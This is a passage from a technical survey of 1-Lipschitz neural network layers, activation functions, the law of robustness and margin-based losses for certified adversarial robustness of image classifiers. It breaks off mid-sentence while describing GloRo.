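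The first inequality uses 2ab ≤ a² + b², the next equality uses the symmetry of M, and the last step cancels the bracket against Dᵢᵢ². If the columns of P are perpendicular, M is diagonal and PD is exactly orthogonal.

If the columns of P are not orthogonal, the layer shrinks some inputs. Two columns of length 1 with inner product 0.5 give PD the singular values 1 and 0.58. For a Gaussian matrix of width 1,000, the many small inner products add up, and the typical gain falls to about 0.2. Prach and Lampert therefore initialize P as the identity or with random orthogonal columns. They expected training to keep the matrices near orthogonal, because matrices far from orthogonal produce a smaller range of outputs and so a higher loss. In one trained convolution they examined, with Jacobian J, most diagonal entries of JᵀJ were close to 1 and most other entries were close to 0.

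### Residual layers without the extra one

The sum rule gives a residual block x + φ(x) a bound of 1 + Lip(φ), which is above 1 unless the branch is constant. The convex potential layer (CPL, 2022) avoids this by tying the weights on both sides of the activation together:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. At any input, the Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖₂²)WᵀΛW, where the diagonal matrix Λ holds the slopes. The eigenvalues of WᵀΛW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1.

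The sum rule would give this layer a bound of 3, and a stack of 50 such layers a bound of about 7 × 10²³. The proof gives 1 for the whole stack because it uses the sign of the branch, which is always opposite to that of the identity. CPL needs the spectral norm of W, which it estimates by power iteration.

SLL (2023) replaces that estimate with the absolute sums from AOL. It computes x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where T is diagonal with entries Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ and the qᵢ are learnable positive numbers. WT^(−1/2) has norm at most 1 by AOL's argument, so the proof for CPL also applies to SLL.

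The Sandwich layer (2023) comes from the semidefinite condition behind LipSDP. In the simplified form that Brau and colleagues give, it computes Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where a single Cayley transform supplies both matrices so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For ReLU, this condition would allow the output to be doubled while keeping the constant at most 1. With one neuron, A = B = 1/√2 and no bias, the doubled layer is exactly ReLU(x), whose constant is 1. In general, multiplying the matrix norms guarantees a bound of 1 only without the doubling, so the condition builds in a tighter bound that LipSDP would otherwise have to compute after training.

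### Convolutions and padding

These maps produce matrices, but a convolution's matrix is too large to build. Making the rearranged kernel orthogonal instead does not make the convolution orthogonal.

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) uses the Fourier transform instead. It applies the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency, which gives an orthogonal circular convolution that still maps real images to real images. LOT and BRO also apply their own maps to the matrix at each frequency.

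The resulting kernel usually covers the whole image, so these layers do the multiplication in the Fourier domain. On a 32 × 32 grid, that takes 1,024 matrices, with about 114 times as many entries as a 3 × 3 kernel. The layers also need a forward and an inverse Fourier transform, during both training and inference.

LOT and BRO pad the image with zeros before the transform and crop the output to reduce the mixing of opposite edges. The certificate stays valid but becomes somewhat less exact, because cropping discards any signal that has moved into the border. Lai and colleagues report a minor drop in the norm.

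Other layers work on the kernel directly. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, 2019) builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 matrices by chaining 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 convolutions with one orthogonal mixing of the channels. A 1 × 2 convolution can be made orthogonal by keeping the part of each pixel's channel vector that lies in some subspace and taking the rest from the neighbouring pixel. The finished kernel runs as an ordinary convolution.

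SOC applies a skew-symmetric kernel repeatedly and sums the results with the weights of the exponential series. It has to do this for every input, so there is no finished kernel to store. AOL computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself, and the amount of computation this takes does not depend on the image size. Its guarantee holds for both zero and circular padding.

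### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

The optimiser can also keep a matrix orthogonal without any map inside the network. Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices is an established technique, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, say that to their knowledge nobody had used it for certification. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. Their method starts from an orthogonal matrix X and updates it as follows:

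1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss.
2. Subtract X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX). This is the projection onto the tangent space, and it removes the part of the step that would change lengths.
3. Multiply the result by Xᵀ, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix, and scale it by the negative learning rate to get A.
4. Replace X by X·exp(A).

Since exp(A) is orthogonal, so is the new X. The actual method uses Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over time and divides each entry by a running estimate of its size. If Adam is applied to the skew-symmetric matrix from step 3, the result stays skew-symmetric, because mirrored entries have equal size and are divided by the same number. The printed algorithm leaves out the conversion to a skew-symmetric matrix, so X would drift away from orthogonality in a program that followed it literally.

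Computing the full exponential at every update would be slow, but the learning rate is around 0.001, so A is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, add a third-order term for norms up to 0.25 and a fourth-order term for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential only above that. SOC cannot save work this way because it exponentiates the whole parameter matrix, while LipNeXt exponentiates a single small update.

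Each update introduces only a tiny error. If A turns a plane by an angle ω, the second-order formula stretches vectors in that plane by a factor of √(1 + ω⁴/4). Below the 0.05 threshold, this factor exceeds 1 by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, so in exact arithmetic 10,000 updates could stretch a vector by at most 0.2%. Once per epoch, the method removes the accumulated error by computing the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replacing X with UVᵀ. This is the polar factor that LOT also uses, and it is the orthogonal matrix closest to X in the Frobenius norm.

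A second stabiliser adapts Lookahead, a technique that averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, Hu and colleagues instead add up the matrices A from the last few steps and apply half of the total to the older X. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the projection lowered CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and leaving out Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

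### Shifts in place of convolutions

According to Brau and colleagues, no known update of this kind acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. It multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the resulting channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The shift is circular and only rearranges values, so the whole operation is orthogonal. It resembles the small convolutions in BCOP, since R determines which combinations of channels move and which stay. Another orthogonal matrix and an activation follow, and each block spreads information further across the image.

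*LipNeXt* motivates the shift with a theorem about depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately) with circular padding. If such a filter preserves the length of every input, its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and possibly change its sign.

The theorem holds for kernels at most half as wide and half as high as the image. To preserve lengths, a filter's kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a one-dimensional kernel has at least two nonzero entries, we can shift a copy until its first nonzero entry lies on the last nonzero entry of the original. The nonzero entries overlap nowhere else, so the inner product is the product of two nonzero numbers, which is not zero. The same argument works in two dimensions if we read the entries row by row.

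A wider kernel can wrap around the image and overlap its copy in a second place. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has length 1 and is perpendicular to both of its shifted copies, so convolving with it preserves all lengths even though it isn't a shift. Hu and colleagues state no limit on the width, and their proof uses only the conditions that the entries sum to ±1 and their squares sum to 1, which this kernel satisfies. The missing limit hardly matters for 3 × 3 kernels on ordinary images. The theorem doesn't restrict convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being simple shifts, as BCOP shows.

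The share of shifted channels has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted and 53.6% with none. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel destroys information about where features were. The type of padding mattered less. Without a position signal, zero padding did slightly better than circular padding (72.4% against 72.1%), perhaps because the zeros mark the edges. With a learned position signal added to the input, circular padding did better (73.2% against 72.6%).

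### Seven layers under equal training budgets

By 2024 many 1-Lipschitz layers existed, but their published scores came from networks of different sizes and training times. Prach and colleagues compared seven of them in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimiser. Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so slower layers got fewer passes through the data. They tested networks with 1.5 to 100 million parameters and tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration. The table gives the highest CRA each layer reached at any size after 24 hours, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Imagenette is a small set of higher-resolution photographs.

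| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

SOC was best on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. Exact orthogonality was not decisive. Cayley layers are orthogonal but did worst on three of the four datasets (tied with SLL on CIFAR-100), and CPL layers did well on most of the datasets even though they can shrink distances. Prach and colleagues also found no sign of vanishing gradients in the layers that can shrink distances.

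They suggest that starting close to the identity matters more. CPL, SLL and SOC contain an identity term, AOL and LOT start from the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. This fits the CIFAR-10 results fairly well, but SLL's results on the other datasets less well. It may also explain why shrinking was not a problem in practice. CPL leaves unchanged every direction that W maps to zero, and AOL's matrices become nearly orthogonal during training.

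The methods differed more in computation and memory than in accuracy. Training with CPL took only slightly longer per epoch than with standard convolutions, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower. Computing LOT's weights takes roughly 4ct/(bk²) times as much computation as a standard convolution on a whole batch, with c channels, t Newton steps, batch size b and kernel width k. With 512 channels, ten steps, a batch of 256 and 3 × 3 kernels, the ratio is about 9, and it doubles when the number of channels doubles. LOT also needed so much memory that its largest CIFAR network did not fit into 80 GB.

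At inference, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as a standard convolution, while CPL, SLL and SOC needed extra convolutions. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for general use, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed is critical. The medium-sized networks usually did better than the largest ones, which completed fewer epochs in the same time. The ranking therefore applies to a single processor and a day of training.

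### What later layers changed

In 2025, Lai and colleagues swapped the convolutional layers in LiResNet, a larger residual architecture, and trained with millions of extra synthetic images. Cholesky, another orthogonal map, makes the columns of θ perpendicular one at a time. The training loss includes the estimated norm of the regularised convolution, which has no built-in constraint.

| Layer in LiResNet | Convolutional layers | CRA, CIFAR-10 | CRA, CIFAR-100 |
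|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 76.6% | 47.4% |
| SLL | 12 | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| Regularised convolution | 12 | 78.1% | 48.9% |
| SOC | 12 | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| BRO | 12 | 78.3% | 49.1% |

The spread on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.2 percentage points in the 2024 comparison to 1.9. Cayley layers moved from last place to within a point of the best, even though memory limits allowed only half as many of them. The architecture, the loss and the data all changed between the two comparisons, so the tables cannot show which of these helped. Among the best layers, the choice hardly affected accuracy. BRO led SOC by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and trailed it on CIFAR-100 at the larger radius of 108/255, with 27.2% against 27.8%.

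BRO's clearer advantage is that it uses less memory, with twelve layers fitting where only two LOT layers did. BRO still computes with complex numbers in the Fourier domain, which Hu and colleagues note keeps it from using the fast low-precision arithmetic of modern processors. LipNeXt uses only ordinary matrix products and shifts in its forward pass, and it trains in a 16-bit format. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million.

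## Activation functions, network size and what a bounded network can represent

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, but a network also needs activation functions between them, and ReLU sets part of the signal to zero. If every layer has norm at most 1, no later layer can restore the lost length. The network's true Lipschitz constant may then be well below the proven bound of 1.

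### What ReLU loses

The function |x| can be written as a two-layer network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), in which each layer has norm √2. Dividing each layer by its norm turns the function into |x|/2 and gives a Lipschitz bound of 1, the product of the new layer norms. The true constant is 1/2, because only one hidden unit is active at a time and each layer therefore multiplies a change in x by 1/√2. The certified radii are thus half as large as the exact constant would allow.

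Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a general version. Suppose all weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, and the activation acts on each unit separately, is 1-Lipschitz and never decreases. Then any such network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere is linear. The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output. Since no layer can lengthen the gradient, it can only reach the input with length 1 if no layer shortens it. Every unit that contributes to the output must therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere, so its activation at most adds a constant.

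This rules out an exact |x| but not a close approximation, at least on a bounded interval. A ReLU network of width 2 can map the x-axis to a line in the plane and then fold it gradually. Each layer rotates the plane so that ReLU clips a small component of the negative half and leaves the positive half unchanged. The clipping turns the negative half by an angle α and multiplies its length by cos α. After N layers with α = 180°/N, the negative half lies on top of the positive half. The positive half still has slope 1, and the negative half has slope −cosᴺ(180°/N), which is −0.61 for 10 layers and −0.95 for 100.

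Depth does not help if the weights obey the ℓ∞ constraint, under which the absolute values in each row of a matrix sum to at most 1. In such a ReLU network with a single input, the slopes of any unit at two different points differ by at most 1, and neither clipping nor weighted sums can push the difference above 1. Since |x| has slopes of −1 and 1, the largest multiple of |x| that a network of any depth can represent is |x|/2. Anil and colleagues credit Huster and colleagues (2018) with proving that these networks cannot approximate |x|.

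### Sorting instead of clipping

MaxMin, also called MinMax, replaces two values with their maximum and minimum. With it, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced, sorts larger groups of values. At any input it only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient.

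They measured the practical effect with pairs of probability distributions. For each pair, the 1-Lipschitz function that best separates the two average outputs is a cone, which has slope 1 everywhere, and the best separation is exactly 1. The networks reached the following values. (FullSort sorts a whole layer as a single group.)

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
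|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Classification rarely needs a slope of 1 everywhere, so the loss should be smaller there. On MNIST, Anil and colleagues trained networks with orthonormal weights and a proven bound of 10. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was about 8, which would make the bound at most 1.25 times too high, while the GroupSort network came closer to 10. The ReLU network's slope stayed high because more of its units were active on most inputs, which made it closer to linear. FullSort did best on the cones, but it is often harder to train than MaxMin.

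GroupSort networks with groups of two can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. For inputs measured in ℓ2, the theorem limits each row of the first weight matrix to Euclidean length 1 and each row of the later matrices to an absolute sum of 1. The proof places two networks side by side and sorts their outputs f and g, which gives max(f, g) and min(f, g). By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions closed under max and min can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if it can also match any two values at any two points, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points.

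The construction fails for spectral norms, because two first layers of norm 1 that take the same input can have a joint norm of √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether the theorem holds for the orthogonal networks that most ℓ2 certificates use. The restriction to scalar functions also reduces the certified radius in classification. With a separate scalar network for each class, the difference between two logits is only guaranteed to be 2-Lipschitz, so the radius is m/2 instead of m/√2. For ℓ∞, the theorem extends to several outputs.

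### Activations that reflect

MaxMin leaves a pair of values unchanged if the larger comes first and otherwise reflects the pair across the diagonal, which swaps them. Householder activations, which Singla, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2022, use a reflection learned during training. For a learned unit vector v, they return z if v·z is positive and z − 2(v·z)v otherwise. The two formulas agree where v·z = 0, so the function is continuous, and both preserve the length of z. MaxMin is the case v = (1, −1)/√2.

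LipNeXt uses an even simpler reflection called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that rotating the channels, applying β-Abs with β = 0.5 and rotating back gives exactly MaxMin. The orthogonal matrices on either side can absorb the rotations, so the two activations can represent the same functions. They also compare activations by CRA at 36/255.

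| Activation in LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 72.5% | 43.2% |

The activations in the first two rows are equally expressive, so the difference of about 0.2 or 0.3 points between them must come from training or chance. All the results in the table are within a point of each other. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower result for β = 1 to the loss of the identity map, since no channel then passes through unchanged. They did not test ReLU.

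Length-preserving activations can still limit which functions a network can represent. Prach and Lampert showed in 2023 that networks with MaxMin, or with any activation made of two linear pieces, cannot represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function, even of a single variable. Their N-activation has slopes 1, −1 and 1, and the network learns the positions of the two kinks. Networks that use it can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that has finitely many linear pieces.

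### Why residual ReLU layers escape the problem

The theorem on linearity assumes that layers alternate between a matrix and an activation, so it does not cover residual layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which CPL uses. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and no bias, such a layer maps a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)), so it computes MaxMin exactly using ReLU.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) use this identity in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. Any piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and the layers can compute these maximums and minimums one comparison at a time.

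The first theorem allows unlimited width and depth. It does not constrain the norm of the first linear map and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. A second theorem constrains every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. The network carries the input unchanged in d channels and uses the other three for the comparisons. This construction requires additional linear maps between the residual layers, which the usual architectures lack.

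Neither theorem covers the networks trained for certification so far, whose first map has norm at most 1. Murari and colleagues also extend the approximation result to several outputs, but the approximating networks are then not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Still, the results show that ReLU itself is not the obstacle and that its place in the layer matters.

### Boolean functions and ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ certificates, ordinary networks have a more serious limitation than the loss of slope. The Boolean function OR on d inputs is 0 only if all inputs are 0. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) − ½ is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and its sign computes OR with a certified radius of ½ at every Boolean input.

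In any network whose matrix rows have absolute sums of at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz and act on each unit separately, at least one of the d inputs changes the output by at most 1/d when it alone is switched on, starting from all zeros. For a first-layer unit, the absolute changes from switching on each input alone add up to at most 1, because each change is at most the absolute value of one weight. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum with total absolute weight at most 1, so the same limit holds for it and, layer by layer, for the output. The output must cross zero when the input with the smallest effect is switched on, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d) either before or after that change. For 784 inputs, as on MNIST, that is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5.

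Zhang and colleagues had already avoided this limit in 2021 with ℓ∞-distance networks. Each neuron computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the ℓ∞ distance from its input to a learned point w plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, this is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any w, so the weights need no constraint. With w = 0 and b = −½, a single neuron computes OR with the full radius of ½. The neurons are hard to train because the gradient passes through only the largest entry of |x − w|, so they began training with an ℓp norm and gradually increased p.

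In 2022, a related group analysed the failure on Boolean functions and introduced SortNet. A SortNet neuron adds a bias to each input, sorts the absolute values in decreasing order and takes a weighted sum, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron, while spreading it lets more inputs receive a gradient. With the weights (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), training can avoid sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest remaining absolute value. The i-th largest value is then selected with probability equal to its weight.

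### The law of robustness

Approximation theorems do not limit how large a network must be. The best-known result on size is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved under three main assumptions:

1. The labels are noisy, so that their variance for a given input averages σ² > 0 over the n independent training examples.
2. The d-dimensional inputs, scaled to length about 1, satisfy isoperimetry: any L-Lipschitz function of them rarely strays from its average by much more than L/√d. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
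3. The network has p parameters whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and its output changes in a controlled way when they change.

If the mean squared training error is below σ² by an amount ε, then with high probability the network's Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them with a constant of order 1 takes about n·d.

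The proof first bounds the probability that a single L-Lipschitz function fits n noisy labels. By isoperimetry, such a function is nearly constant on most inputs, so this probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Placing a smooth bump on each training point nearly matches this limit, using n(d + 1) parameters and keeping the Lipschitz constant of order 1.

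| Dataset | Training images n | Values per image d | n·d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |

These figures are probably too high, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in an image, and they count all 14 million images. The law then requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size that networks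 had already reached. They call the comparison highly speculative.

The number of parameters the law requires also depends on the certified radius. When inputs are scaled to length 1, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that separates labels of ±1 has a certified radius about as large as the spread of the data. If CIFAR-10 pixel values typically differ from their averages by 0.25, an image is about 13.9 away from the average image, or 98 times the usual radius of 36/255. A score that falls from 1 to 0 over the usual radius therefore has a constant of 98 on the scaled inputs. For that constant, the law requires only nd/98², or about 16,000 parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

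The numerical constants weaken the guarantee further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant as (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where c measures how well isoperimetry holds and Q is p times a logarithmic factor plus a small term. The theorem also requires nε² ≥ 4,096·ln(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 5%, ε must be at least 0.69, which would require about 22% of ±1 labels to be wrong. Even with ε = c = 1, the guaranteed limit exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The law describes how the Lipschitz constant scales, but the value it guarantees is far too low to matter for real image classifiers.

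Later work has relaxed several of the law's assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) first conjectured the law with no limit on the weights, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) claims a proof for piecewise linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor. With three layers, a limit on the weights is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke found a counterexample without one. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of order n·d for classifiers. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound that *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports as order n^(1/d). This is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the law is very weak without some assumption about the data.

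The noise assumption is harder to relax. Without noise, a small network might fit the data perfectly with a low Lipschitz constant. As Bubeck and Sellke point out, the law also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise. Certified classifiers often fit their training data poorly, so the law may not apply to them.

Where the law applies, it limits the true Lipschitz constant, not how far a proven bound lies above it. More parameters make a low constant possible, but the product bound can rise at the same time, as Khromov and Singh saw in their widest networks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) measured both a product bound and a lower estimate from the Jacobian as networks grew, and only the lower estimate matched the changes in robust accuracy. Larger models have also raised certified accuracy, but this alone does not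 confirm the law, since size also helps a constrained network fit its data.

### Corners and the need for extra pieces

Networks with ReLU, MaxMin or β-Abs activations are usually piecewise linear, and for piecewise linear networks even an exact Lipschitz constant cannot certify some robust points. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* attributes this to corners in the decision boundary. The points at distance ε from a corner form an arc, but the points with a given margin lie on flat pieces.

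Suppose one class occupies the region where both coordinates are negative, and the score is max(x, y), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The point (1, 1) is √2 away from that class, but its certified radius is only 1. With d coordinates, the ratio of true distance to certified radius can reach √d. In the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and ε, the score is below ε, so no point can be certified at radius ε. Only the points within ε of the origin are actually not robust at that radius, and they make up 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten.

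A different score with the same decision boundary can avoid the problem. If the score equals the distance to the boundary, the certificate is exact at every point. Brau and colleagues call such models signed distance classifiers. A piecewise linear network can only approximate this score, and it needs extra linear pieces to do so. In two dimensions, adding a third linear function along the diagonal raises the worst certificate near the corner from 71% to 92% of the true distance. The extra pieces need capacity beyond whatever the law of robustness requires.

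In high dimensions, a single maximum of linear functions would need exponentially many pieces to round off the corner. A deep network needs far fewer because it can combine coordinates in pairs and approximate √(x² + y²) by repeated folding. This agrees with the cone experiments, where MaxMin improved with depth.

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity* warns that the extra capacity could make robustness generalise less well to new data, and recommends smooth activations instead. LipNeXt already contains one curved operation, a final pooling step that takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. This step is 1-Lipschitz and preserves the gradient's length wherever the channel is not zero. Hu and colleagues did not replace it in any of their ablations, so its effect on the certificates is unknown.

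## Training for large certified radii

A bounded network can represent many functions, and the loss function determines which one it learns. Rescaling the logits leaves every certified radius unchanged, so a loss can enlarge the radii only by enlarging the margins relative to the Lipschitz bound. Certifying the usual radius of 36/255 with a bound of 1 requires a margin of at least √2 · 36/255, or about 0.20.

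During training, the margin is M = F_y − max_{j≠y} F_j, where y is the correct class. It is negative when the network misclassifies the image.

### Cross-entropy at different scales

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin. Unlike the certified radius, this loss depends on the scale of the logits. A margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.60, and multiplying the logits by ten lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing the radius.

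In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy under bounds from 1 to 128. The second and third columns below are calculated from the formulas above. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attack algorithms, at the larger radius of 0.5.

| Bound L | Margin needed for 36/255 | Two-class loss at that margin | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack |
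|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 0.002 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 128, a margin of 5 already brings the loss below 0.01 but certifies a radius of only 0.028. Moving the decision boundary further away would then barely reduce the loss.

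With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the loss never levels off at the margins the network can reach, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already large enough. Raising a margin from −0.05 to 0.05 corrects a mistake and lowers the loss by 0.050. Raising one from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.037 but adds nothing to CRA at 36/255. Both changes use the network's limited slope, so enlarging margins that are already sufficient leaves less slope for hard images. If the logits were 20 times larger, the two changes would lower the loss by 1.0 and 0.00004, respectively.

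The 1-Lipschitz network in the first row of the table was trained without regard to its margins, yet it certified 89% of the images it classified correctly. Its main weakness was that it misclassified so many. This result does not support Brau and colleagues' warning that such a network may have certificates close to zero. Plain cross-entropy gives small radii when the logits can grow large enough for the loss to level off early.

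The certificate in the last row is also loose. Almost a third of the images withstood the attack at radius 0.5, but fewer than 1% had a certificate at less than a third of that radius. Attacks can miss adversarial perturbations, but a gap this wide suggests that the network's slopes stay far below 128. Some of the looseness probably comes from the architecture. Under the bound, each residual block can stretch distances by a factor of 1.71, but some blocks average their output with an unchanged copy of the input, and copying has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

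### Temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature t before softmax has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the bound by 1/t. The table therefore also shows, roughly, how a 1-Lipschitz network performs when trained at temperatures from 1 down to 1/128. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/4 raises both clean accuracy and CRA. Lowering it further to 1/16 raises clean accuracy by 7.3 points but lowers CRA by 14.9 points.

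Chiron and colleagues credit Béthune and colleagues (2022) with showing that, for a network with its Lipschitz constant fixed at 1, the temperature controls the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Prach and Lampert made it an explicit parameter in the loss for AOL networks the same year. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified robust accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more.

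### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss asks directly for the margin that a radius ε requires:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

If a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 correctly classifies an image with a margin of 0.15, the certified radius is 0.106, which is short of 36/255. The hinge loss is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. It falls at a constant rate as the margin grows and reaches zero at a margin of 0.20, where the image stops influencing training.

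Lipschitz-margin training, from Tsuzuku and colleagues, uses cross-entropy but first adds √2·L·ε to every logit except the correct one. A low loss then requires the correct class to win even after the worst change that the bound allows. Subtracting the same offset ξ from the correct logit is equivalent, since softmax depends only on differences. Prach and Lampert's version includes the temperature:

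t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F − ξe_y)/t), y),

where e_y is a vector with 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, this is t·log(1 + e^((ξ − M)/t)).

The next table shows these losses, with ξ = 0.20, for the image with margin 0.15 and another with margin 0.50. The rate is how fast the loss falls as the margin grows, so it measures how strongly each image influences the weights.

| Two-class loss | Loss at margin 0.15 | Rate at 0.15 | Rate at 0.50 |
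|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Hinge | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset, t = 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Offset, t = 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.002 |

On a 1-Lipschitz network, the offset alone changes little. At temperature t = 1, an image whose certified radius is already large enough contributes almost as much to the gradient as one whose radius is too small. At t = 0.05, the loss is close to a smoothed hinge, and it converges to the hinge loss as t approaches zero.

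### An extra class and an offset for each rival

GloRo, the method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turns certification into a classification problem. If the network predicts class j, GloRo adds an artificial class ⊥, meaning "not certified", with the logit

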